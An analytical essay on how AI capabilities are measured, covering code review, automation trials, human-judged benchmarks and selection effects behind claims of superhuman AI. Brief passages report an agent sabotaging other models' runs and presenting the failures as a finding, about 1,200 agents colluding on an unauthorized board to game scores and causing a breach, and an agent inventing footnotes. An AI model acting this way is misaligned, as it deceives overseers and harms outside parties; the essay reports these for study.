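*Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), a study by the nonprofit METR, compared two ways of judging the same code. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, 18 tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff read the code, they found none that a project could have accepted as it stood. It often lacked documentation or new tests, or was untidy. METR estimated that even code that passed every test would take a programmer 20 to 30 minutes to fix, about a third of the time an experienced programmer would need to do the whole task.

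METR followed this with a larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark of real software problems with automatic tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from three projects. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR accounted for this inconsistency in its estimate of one half.

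These comparisons suggest that AI systems are weaker where success is hard to score, because the same systems looked much worse once people judged everything that matters about the code. They also show that the tests had overstated what the systems could do. But the systems had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. Some of the faults are also easy to describe, so a company could put "add documentation" on a checklist and train for it. The newest systems in the larger comparison date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

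### Can AI do Epoch's work?

In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate three tasks from the group's own work (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). One was to write a newsletter article about a set of survey results. The researcher gave the AI system about forty comments over two rounds and still decided it would be easier to start again from scratch.

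By October Epoch had built a larger test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. The score was the share of items met on the checklist Epoch would use for a person, and 100% meant Epoch could safely hand over the task.

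*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

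In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Again, none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center about as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks.

The contrast between defined and open-ended tasks is good evidence of weakness, but 11 tasks from one organization are a small sample, and the checklists partly reflect Epoch's own taste. Epoch had also dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and removing tasks that AI can do makes its failure on all the others less surprising. The best average rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, so if the tasks stayed comparable, whatever holds these models back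 is changing quickly.

It is also unclear how much of the weakness comes from the difficulty of scoring. Epoch's researcher predicted in February that AI would improve more slowly at writing than at coding, partly because companies can't easily measure whether one article is better than another. But companies also have a financial reason to favor coding. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs, with median pay of around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives a total roughly nine times as large for software. A company might therefore neglect writing even if a program could grade it perfectly.

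### Two tests with human judges

AI systems do well on at least one benchmark that relies on human judges, so they aren't weak everywhere that people have to do the judging. Epoch AI reports that by early 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched the human professionals in OpenAI's comparison of office work, where experts were the judges.

AI does much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which also relies on human judges. The index consists of paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design, and evaluators compare the AI's work with what a professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system at first matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. A later model, Claude Fable 5, did so on 15.8%.

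Both tests use human judges, so human judging can't explain the difference. The freelance projects may be harder because they take people several days and combine many kinds of media. The low early scores were also partly a measurement problem. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* concludes that the first evaluations probably did not get the best out of the models. Later evaluations used better software for letting a model act on a computer, so some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may reflect better testing.

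A very strict standard can also make a system look worse than it is. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks, in which the model has to work from thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Suppose that a task has 30 criteria and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 30 is

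$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

A model that gets most things right could therefore score 3%. But strict scoring only partly explains the low results, because on 31 of the tasks no model met even half of the criteria.

### More code, but not much more software

Another approach is to look at what people produce with AI's help. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not increase as much as either.

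We would expect this pattern if AI were good at writing code, which a computer can test, and bad at deciding what is worth building, which it can't. But a similar gap could arise without any such weakness. If coding takes up a share $s$ of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding $k$ times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

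An increase of 180% means that $k$ is 2.8. If coding takes 36% of the time, the denominator is 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 0.77, so the team can make about 30% more releases. In this example, AI has not sped up the other 64% of the work, such as agreeing on a design, reviewing the code and talking to customers. It may be bad at those jobs, or nobody may have asked it to do them.

Coding activity is also an imprecise measure, since two programmers can write very different amounts of code for the same feature. The study is weak evidence about what AI can do, but much better evidence that a large increase in something easy to count can come with a small increase in what people wanted.

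### What prominent benchmarks leave out

Epoch's graders and METR's maintainers at least looked at the work, but for many kinds of work nobody has done even that. Barres, Barton and colleagues argue in *Harder than the Task* (2026) that benchmarks mostly ignore the difficulties that come from working in an organization. They give the example of a personnel officer who, after a merger, has to work out the date from which some employees' years of service count. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, some of the information may be confidential, and the deadline may be close.

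The researchers collected 522 prominent benchmarks from industry indices, papers that leading conferences had singled out, and AI companies' reports on their main models. They then used an AI model to check each benchmark's paper for six organizational conditions, such as scattered information, the need for someone's approval and conflicting interests, and required it to support each finding with a quotation.

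Only 118 of the benchmarks (23%) included any of the six conditions, and about half of those included just one. For comparison, the researchers also examined 523 benchmarks explicitly about organizations or games, since players in a game also have their own interests.

| | Prominent benchmarks | Benchmarks about organizations or games |
|---|---|---|
| Paper mentions at least one condition | 60% | 93% |
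| Benchmark includes at least one | 23% | 77% |
| Results measure at least one separately | 16% | 57% |

Researchers have built tests that include these conditions, but those tests seldom become prominent. This is starting to change. Only one of the 49 prominent benchmarks from before 2023 included an organizational condition, compared with 42 of the 129 from 2026. Even the newer tests tend to simplify office life. Of the 66 prominent benchmarks in which information was scattered or contradictory, only four required knowledge held by a colleague.

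The count supports the idea that measurements are missing, with two reservations. Two of the four researchers work for Mercor, which sells expert-made data and tests to AI companies and would benefit if those companies decided they needed new kinds. A benchmark may also include conditions that its paper doesn't describe.

Some of the missing work is easy to score. The date in the merger example has a correct answer, so a program could mark it instantly. But a benchmark would also need realistic colleagues for the AI system to ask. Designers often use AI models to play these colleagues, and it is still unclear whether the models behave enough like real people.

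Finally, a missing measurement can hide a weakness as easily as a strength. Barres had earlier helped build τ²-bench, a customer-service test that compares an AI agent acting alone with one that has to guide a customer through the steps. The agents' success rate dropped substantially when they had to guide someone, a weakness that a test of the agent alone would have missed.

An incident in July 2026 revealed that AI agents were strong at coordinating. According to Barres and colleagues, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board while trying to game their scores, which led to a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This coordination was alarming, but few prominent benchmarks would have shown that the agents were capable of it.

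### Persuading strangers

Researchers can measure persuasion even though two judges can easily disagree about who won a debate. They can randomly assign people to talk to a person or an AI system, then ask those people what they believe or count how much money they give.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, report experiments in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* in which AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Debate champions are among the best people at this kind of argument, so the AI systems' performance was superhuman on that measure.

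This is strong evidence that an ability can go unnoticed for lack of measurement. This ability already existed, but researchers couldn't count it as an AI success until someone had built an experiment to detect it. Other abilities may be undetected for the same reason, though we can't tell from one case how many.

AI systems may have learned to persuade by training on a score. Companies have long trained chatbots against models of what people prefer, and learning to write answers that people like may also teach a system to persuade them. The result also comes from settings that the researchers created, and a canvasser who is good at talking to people on their doorsteps might do less well in an experiment.

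A donation shows that someone was persuaded, but not that the argument was honest or that the charity used the money well. An AI system that could persuade any mayor to adopt its housing policy might still recommend a bad one.

If AI systems are better than experts at persuading people, people who grade hard-to-score work may give a weak memo a high mark because it is convincing. Graders who examine the work in detail, as Epoch's did, have some protection against this, but a busy client may not.

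### When easy checking doesn't help

OpenAI's figures on its own research don't fit well with the idea that AI agents' success depends mainly on how easily their work can be checked. In October 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figure was 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026).

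Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for *inference*, the process of running a trained model to answer users. A computer can test whether inference code gives the right output and measure how fast it runs. Checking whether an agent has correctly judged the health of a training run seems no easier, and may be harder.

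The two kinds of task differ in other ways. Inference code has to work with a large, complicated system, where a small mistake can spoil the result, while much of monitoring may be routine. The figures therefore show that other sources of difficulty can outweigh checking, but not that checking is unimportant.

Some results from games also fit the idea that AI systems improve quickly where there is a score. Epoch tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which a computer can check exactly whether the player won. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty within six months. But at the hardest difficulty, the best model won only 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports little evidence that models learned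 from experience when they played the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly.

In an even simpler example from February, an Epoch AI researcher trying to automate Epoch's own work asked AI agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack. A program could check most of the copy word by word. One agent struggled even to select the text, and another copied the main text but made up the footnotes. The agents probably had trouble because they had to work by looking at a screen and clicking. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that the tasks agents could handle this way were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in METR's main results. Current agents are probably much better at working this way, as the results on Slay the Spire suggest, but the agents tested in February did poorly even though most of the copy was easy to check.

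OpenAI's figures also cover only the tasks its researchers chose to delegate. Researchers will tend to hand over work they think an agent can do, which raises the success rate. As they come to trust the agents, they may hand over harder work, which would lower the success rate. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore be larger or smaller than the improvement on a fixed set of tasks.

Some work hardly enters these figures. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. They may keep these decisions because the agents are bad at them or because they want to remain in control, and a success rate on delegated tasks can't show which. Epoch's November test is more informative because models had to do some of this work. They tended to reuse existing ideas, rely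 on their first attempt and struggle to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious drawback if a company wants to use such models as judges in place of a checker.

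## How much of the list of superhuman successes is due to selection?

Claims that AI can surpass human experts usually rest on a few famous results. The table lists thirteen, including some doubtful ones. The last column shows which ones meet the strict standard of beating the best human experts.

| Task | Metric | Is the metric older than the AI work? | Who can check? | Superhuman? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
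| Chess | Games won | Yes | Anyone who knows the rules | Yes |
| Go | Games won | Yes | Anyone who knows the rules | Yes, in normal play |
| Dota 2, a team video game | Matches won | Yes | Any spectator | Only with a limited choice of characters |
| Protein structure | Distance from the measured structure | Yes, from contests between earlier programs | Laboratories that measured the structure | Yes, though the main rivals were other programs |
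| Programming contests | Problems solved | Yes | The contest's test programs | Narrowly, in one contest |
| Open mathematical problems | Acceptance by a proof checker | Yes | Anyone with a large enough computer | Yes |
| Driving on city streets | Injury crashes per mile | Yes | Anyone with crash reports and mileage | Better than average drivers |
| Persuasion | Donations and changes of opinion | Partly | Researchers who repeat the experiment | Yes, in the experiments |
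| Finding pneumonia in chest X-rays | Agreement with radiologists | No | Radiologists | No, one of four radiologists did better |
| GPQA Diamond, doctorate-level science questions | Share correct | No | Experts in each subject | Better than the average expert |
| ARC-AGI, visual puzzles | Share solved | No | Almost anyone | Better than average online workers |
| SuperGLUE, English-language tests | Mostly share correct | No | English speakers | Unproven |
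| Spotting duplicate questions on Quora | Share correct | No | English speakers | No |

Most of the doubtful entries have metrics that researchers created to test AI, probably because people who design a new test have to find their own humans for comparison and often settle for whoever is available. In contrast, chess had champions and mathematics had famous unsolved problems long before computers, so the standard a machine had to meet was already clear.

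The LessWrong post *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives chess as the clear case of superhuman performance. It lists Elo ratings of about 1500 for the average serious player, 2837 for the best human and 3700 for the best programs. By the Elo formula, the best human would score less than one point in a hundred games against such a program.

Other cases are much less clear. OpenAI's o3 model solved 87.5% of a set of ARC-AGI puzzles, while the average online worker solved about 64%. But o3 tried each puzzle 1,024 times, which cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person can solve one for about $5. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond and that leading models scored 85–88%. Some experts could score 90% even if the average is 70%, which is one reason the paper proposes comparing AI with the whole range of human performance.

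### When language models "beat" people

Two years after Microsoft announced that its system had surpassed people on SuperGLUE, humans ranked eighth on that leaderboard. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines where the human scores on such tests of natural language understanding (NLU) came from.

On SuperGLUE's yes-or-no questions, people scored 89% and the best of the leading systems 92.4%. The systems answered the whole test, but the people answered only 100 questions, about 3% of it. With so few questions, chance typically moves a score of 89% by

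$$\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{100}} \approx 0.03$$

or about three percentage points, so the gap of 3.4 points is weak evidence that the system was better. On another of the tasks, the human workers earned $3.60 an hour, which is unlikely to have brought out their best work.

Some of the official answers were also wrong. For a question about what affects changes in an object's motion, the answer key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A system trained on similar data can learn the habits of the people who wrote the answers, but a person taking the test has no such help. Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence showed neither that the systems were superhuman nor that people were still better.

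Other researchers altered the questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) tested two models that had beaten human accuracy at deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. One model treated pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10 p.m.?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10 p.m.?" as the same 98% of the time, and the other did so 34% of the time. A third model had scored 93.2 on SQuAD, a test of reading Wikipedia passages on which people scored 91.2. When it read that Aaron was an editor and Mark an actor, it could not say who was *not* an actor, and it failed every question of this type.

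A fair test would also give the altered questions to people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this by adding a distracting sentence to SQuAD passages. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75 to 36, while people's fell from 93 to 80, partly because people made mistakes unrelated to the added sentence. The systems had already scored below people on the original passages, so the study did not overturn a superhuman claim, but it did show that a system can do well on a benchmark by matching words.

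All these language models are old and far less capable than current ones, but newer tests have the same problem with human baselines. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave people and 20 AI models the same questions about images. Thirteen of the models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Even then, people were not at their best, because they could not zoom in on small details. Of 101 papers introducing tests of this kind, 52 gave no human score.

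A claim of superhuman performance should therefore rest on a comparison with the best people, who should answer the same questions as the machine and have good reason to try hard and enough time to do so. The machine's lead should survive changes that would not trouble a person, and whoever reports it should state the cost. Even Go does not fully meet this standard. A commenter on the LessWrong post notes that certain odd tactics reliably fool the best Go programs but would not work on people.

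### Two worlds with the same list

A list of successes depends on what AI can do and on what people can detect. Suppose there are $N$ domains of skilled work, AI is superhuman in a share $s$ of them, and people detect each of these successes with probability $d$. Then on average

$$\text{recorded successes} = N \times s \times d$$

Suppose 20 domains have a crisp metric and 80 have none. In one world, AI is superhuman in 30% of the scorable domains and 10% of the unscorable ones, and people detect 90% of the successes in the first group but 10% in the second. In another world, AI is superhuman in 27% of the scorable domains and 1% of the unscorable ones, and people detect every success.

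| | Scorable domains | Unscorable domains |
|---|---|---|
| Many hidden successes | 20 × 0.30 × 0.9 = 5.4 | 80 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.8 |
| No hidden successes | 20 × 0.27 × 1 = 5.4 | 80 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.8 |

Someone who had only the list could not tell which world they were in, because the two lists have the same length and composition. In the first world AI is superhuman in 14 domains, eight of which have no metric, while in the second it is superhuman in only about six, nearly all of them scorable.

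The list shows only the product of $s$ and $d$, which is 1% for the unscorable domains. AI could be superhuman in 1% of them if people noticed every success, or in all of them if people noticed only 1% of successes. These numbers are invented, but any others would leave the same ambiguity.

$s$ also combines the choice and progress effects, because it depends on both how many domains people have seriously tried and how many of those attempts worked. In the world with no hidden successes, researchers might have tried 2% of the unscorable domains and succeeded in half of those, or tried half and succeeded in 2% of those. More funding would help a great deal in the first case and very little in the second.

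This model assumes that every recorded success is real, which is hard to believe given the language leaderboards. In the world with many hidden successes, 14 of the 20 scorable domains have no superhuman AI. If people wrongly announce a success in a tenth of these, they add 1.4 false entries to the 5.4 real ones, so about a fifth of the scorable entries are false. The length of the list also depends on how people count domains, since chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi could count as three domains or one.

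Selection can also make AI look worse than it is. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the designers of one well-known exam kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Suppose two models can each solve half of all possible questions. A test made only of questions that the first solves and the second fails would score them 100% and 0%.

### What the histories of different fields suggest

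The order of events can help separate the effects. If AI was already superhuman in a field and nobody could see it, the first good test should reveal this almost at once. If progress requires a score, success should come later, after people have used the score to improve their systems.

Speech recognition and protein structure prediction fit the second pattern, in which the metric did much more than uncover an existing ability. Speech systems made many errors when DARPA began scoring them in 1987, then improved over decades. No program predicted protein structures accurately in CASP's first contests, and 26 years passed before AlphaFold 2 did.

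Showing that the metric caused the improvement is harder, because progress before the metric is difficult to measure. In face recognition, for example, few groups had reported results on the same images until a US government program set up a shared test in the 1990s. According to a government report that Raji and colleagues cite, nobody could make informed comparisons between the groups' methods before then. Researchers therefore have no record of the field's earlier progress that they can compare with its progress since.

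Persuasion fits the first pattern better. As far as anyone knows, no company had spent decades trying to raise a persuasion score, yet AI systems already outperformed human experts when researchers ran careful experiments. Training on people's preferences may have helped, though.

Other fields had a crisp metric for decades before AI succeeded in them. Shannon's article on chess appeared 47 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and the first proof checkers came almost 60 years before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A crisp metric was therefore not enough. Chess programmers had the same metric throughout, so the date when programs overtook people depended heavily on hardware and methods.

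The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition was similarly delayed. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes that the main ideas behind deep learning existed in the 1980s. But the computers of 1990 weren't powerful enough to achieve that breakthrough, even with the right benchmark.

AI can improve suddenly on problems where it has lagged behind people, as it did in mathematics. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues listed mathematical word problems among the tests on which people were still far ahead, scoring 87% against 54.2% for the best system. Three years later, AI was proving some of the most famous conjectures in the field.

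### Scored contests that AI has not won

Some tasks have a crisp metric but no superhuman AI. In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, a group of scientists started RoboCup, a yearly robot competition. Its goal is for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the most recent World Cup winners, under the official rules of soccer, by mid-century.

Nobody could dispute the score of such a match, and teams have competed for 29 years. But the first full game between two teams of eleven humanoid robots took place only on July 5, 2026, in Incheon, South Korea. B-Human beat another German team 4–0, according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026). The organizers still have 24 years to reach their goal, so they have not failed. The visibility effect cannot explain why robot soccer is missing from the list of successes, since a win over the world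 champions would be hard to overlook. The choice effect can't easily explain it either, because many research groups chose this problem.

The missing factor may be practice. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that a task suits this kind of training if a system can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and be rewarded for them. A Go program can play thousands of games overnight, but a robot on a real field has to play at normal speed, and somebody has to pick it up and repair it when it falls. Simulated soccer is faster, but a robot trained that way then has to cope with the differences between the simulation and a real field. If practice is the main obstacle, the progress effect depends more on whether attempts are quick and easy to repeat than on whether there is an undisputed winner.

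AI as Normal Technology lists predicting stock prices among the problems on which there has been essentially no progress, even though anyone can score a forecast by the next day, decades of data are available, and a successful forecaster could become very rich. One likely reason is that traders act on any pattern they find, which tends to make the pattern disappear. A clear metric doesn't help a program predict prices if the data no longer contain a pattern it can use.

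This makes it hard to test Wei's prediction that, within a few years, AI will solve any solvable problem that meets the five conditions for easy checking. If stock prices remain unpredictable, Wei can say that the problem was never solvable. The prediction is more useful for tasks that people can already do, such as playing soccer, because those are clearly solvable.

### Abilities that nobody aimed for

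Language models allow another comparison, because they can do many tasks without being trained on each one separately. If they did as well on these tasks as systems built specifically for each task, optimizing for a score would not seem to matter much.

Early results suggested that selection mattered a lot. Declerck and colleagues collected scores for the first ChatGPT on tests it had answered without special training. In one, ChatGPT had to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 64.6%, compared with about 77% for the leading specialized systems and 80% for people. In another, it had to choose the more plausible of two causes or effects and scored 58%, when guessing would have given about 50%. Across a wide range of tasks, it did about 25% worse than specialized systems.

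ChatGPT had therefore gained some ability on most of these tests without anyone training it for them, but the systems trained for each test did much better. This supports the progress effect, although the specialized systems may have gained partly by learning the quirks of the tests. ChatGPT may also have benefited from seeing test questions in its training data. Wohnig and colleagues cite a study in which a later model, GPT-4, correctly filled in a hidden part of the questions in a popular exam 57% of the time, far more often than by chance.

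These scores come from existing tests, so they don't measure abilities that had no test. They also date from early 2023. Later general models overtook human experts on GPQA Diamond, so the disadvantage of lacking a specialized system has shrunk in at least some areas.

### The case that selection explains most of the list

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that it is easy to make computers do things that are hard for people, such as playing checkers, and very hard to make them do what a one-year-old can do, such as moving around a room. AI as Normal Technology argues that this "paradox" comes largely from which tasks researchers discuss.

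Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Across these tasks, difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines. But nobody writes papers about the tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is, and few researchers work on those that seem hopeless for both. If researchers discuss only the other 50 tasks, everything that is hard for people will appear easy for machines, and vice versa.

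The same reasoning applies to the list of superhuman successes. The list leaves out successes without a score, and people tend to forget scored problems on which AI failed. The strict definition of "superhuman" strengthens this pattern because it requires a stated measure, so every valid entry will have one, however good or bad AI is at problems without one.

Companies make a similar selection when they decide what to build. An article in ACM Queue suggests that coding is a popular use of AI partly because people can test whether code works. It warns that companies may dismiss many valuable applications because they can't easily evaluate them. They would then have no successes to report in those areas, even if AI could have done well there.

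Comparing a machine working alone with a person working alone removes still more candidates. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, write that researchers usually consider a problem solved once the best system, without help, beats a human baseline. A system gets little credit in such a comparison for asking a colleague the right question, admitting when it is unsure or helping someone learn. The paper cites research showing that a more accurate AI system can make a team of people and AI do worse, because people find it harder to predict when the system will be wrong.

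Selection convincingly explains why almost all the work on the list can be scored, so it would be a mistake to treat that pattern as a discovery about AI.

### The case that metrics earned their place

Selection affects which successes get noticed, but it cannot make a program win at Go. The fame of the Riemann hypothesis would not make Lean, a proof checker, accept a false proof of it. Researchers had to build systems that could succeed, and in some cases the metric helped create the ability it later measured. AlphaGo learned from the results of its games, and companies trained models in mathematics and code with programs that check answers.

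Choosing scorable problems may also have been a sensible response to experience. If attempts with clear feedback succeed more often, researchers will move toward them, and a count of what people work on will show a strong choice effect. The progress effect would have caused that choice, so researchers' preferences alone would not explain why the list is narrow.

But a clear metric does not always lead to useful work. Raji and colleagues quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms on standard datasets, apparently with no effect on the study of plants or fungi. Those contests had data and a clear score, yet hardly anyone cites them as great achievements. The famous successes also needed a problem that people cared about.

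Selection probably explains most of why the list is so one-sided, while the effect of scores on progress explains much of why it has so many impressive entries. The histories of speech, Go and mathematics are hard to explain unless feedback from scores helped. They don't show how much slower progress would have been without that feedback, because there was no controlled comparison.

### Can a system be superhuman if nobody can score it?

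The visibility effect assumes that an AI system can be superhuman in a domain where no metric shows it. A critic could object that "superhuman" means nothing without a metric, so an AI system cannot be secretly superhuman at writing housing memos. On this view, the eight hidden successes in the first imaginary world are just domains where the question of whether AI is superhuman has no answer.

This objection works for some tasks. *Superhuman isn't well specified* observes that persuasion has many sides. A system might be better than any human at raising donations and worse at winning over a hostile crowd. Without a stated measure, there may be no fact about which of two good persuaders is better overall. If economists rank housing memos differently because they care about different people, there may be no best memo either.

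Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, gives an example of superhuman ability that people could have failed to measure. If, from 1970 onward, people had judged chess programs only by asking grandmasters to grade their moves, this would have worked well for decades, because weak programs make moves that a grandmaster can see are bad. But once the programs became stronger than the grandmasters, their best moves would sometimes have looked like mistakes, and the graders could not have told a slightly better program from a vastly better one. The programs would still have been superhuman, and games against grandmasters would have shown it.

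Some unscorable work has an outcome that nobody has measured, like chess in this story. A doctor's unusual treatment may save more lives even if other doctors would reject it. Other work is hard to score because people want different things from it. If that were true of 30 of the 80 unscorable domains in the model, only the other 50 could clearly contain hidden successes. At a superhuman share of 10%, there would be five hidden successes instead of eight.

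Disagreement about values does not rule out every claim of superhuman performance, though. Suppose one housing memo's predictions of rents, construction and evictions are more accurate than another's, and its proposed policy is better for tenants, landlords and taxpayers alike. Economists with different priorities could all prefer that memo. A system that regularly outperformed the best economists' memos by this much would deserve to be called superhuman, even without agreement on how to weigh tenants against landlords. Such cases may be rare, since most policies help some people and hurt others.

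### Does past success mean evaluators can keep up?

Superhuman systems in chess, Go, protein prediction and mathematics are on the list because evaluators could recognize them. The list would omit any superhuman system that evaluators failed to recognize, so it doesn't show how reliably they will recognize future systems that surpass people at research, medicine or government.

Evaluators notice about 6.2 superhuman abilities in both imaginary worlds. That is all of them in the world with no hidden successes, but only 44% of the 14 in the other. Evaluators in either world could say that they had measured every superhuman system they knew about, so their record is no evidence about how many they missed.

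The record does support a narrower conclusion. If an ordinary computer has checked a proof that no human could find, we have good reason to expect that it can check the next one. Similar confidence is reasonable for any competition in which stronger systems can play one another. The record does not justify extending that confidence to work that has neither a checker nor a contest.

Even scored tests can become less informative as scores approach the maximum. In the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an employee of the evaluator METR writes in a personal capacity that by early 2025 it was already somewhat difficult to use fixed benchmarks to show what models could not do. GPQA had been extremely challenging in early 2024, but models were close to its maximum score about a year later. If a top expert and an AI system both score 100%, the test can't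 show whether the system is slightly better or ten times better.

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* recommends testing AI systems on optimization problems, such as making a program run faster, because a system can keep improving after it passes the best human result. But this requires a quantity that people agree is worth optimizing.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* proposes another approach, which is to look for contradictions. A forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely by June and 40% likely by December has made a mistake, and a person can see that without knowing what will happen. The method can't prove that a forecaster is good, though. A useless system that gave every event a 50% chance by any date would pass this particular check.

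*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) suggests a way to test answers that are too difficult for people to verify in full. People would judge specific claims that an answer is wrong, which may be much easier than judging the whole answer. The models that set the questions must also be able to answer them. The method could extend what evaluators can check if somebody finds the important mistakes and people can understand them.

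These methods may let evaluators keep up in more areas than they can now. But we would need evidence about those areas to know whether the methods work there, and Deep Blue's easily scored victory doesn't provide it. A wrong metric can even make a better system look worse, as Manheim warns about medicine. Suppose radiologists find cancer in 100 out of 10,000 scans. One AI system marks the same 100, and another marks those and 20 more, in patients whose tumors no radiologist can see yet. Graded against the radiologists' findings, the first system gets a perfect score and the second appears to have made 20 mistakes. Later diagnoses would show that the second system was better, but only if somebody had followed up with those 20 patients.
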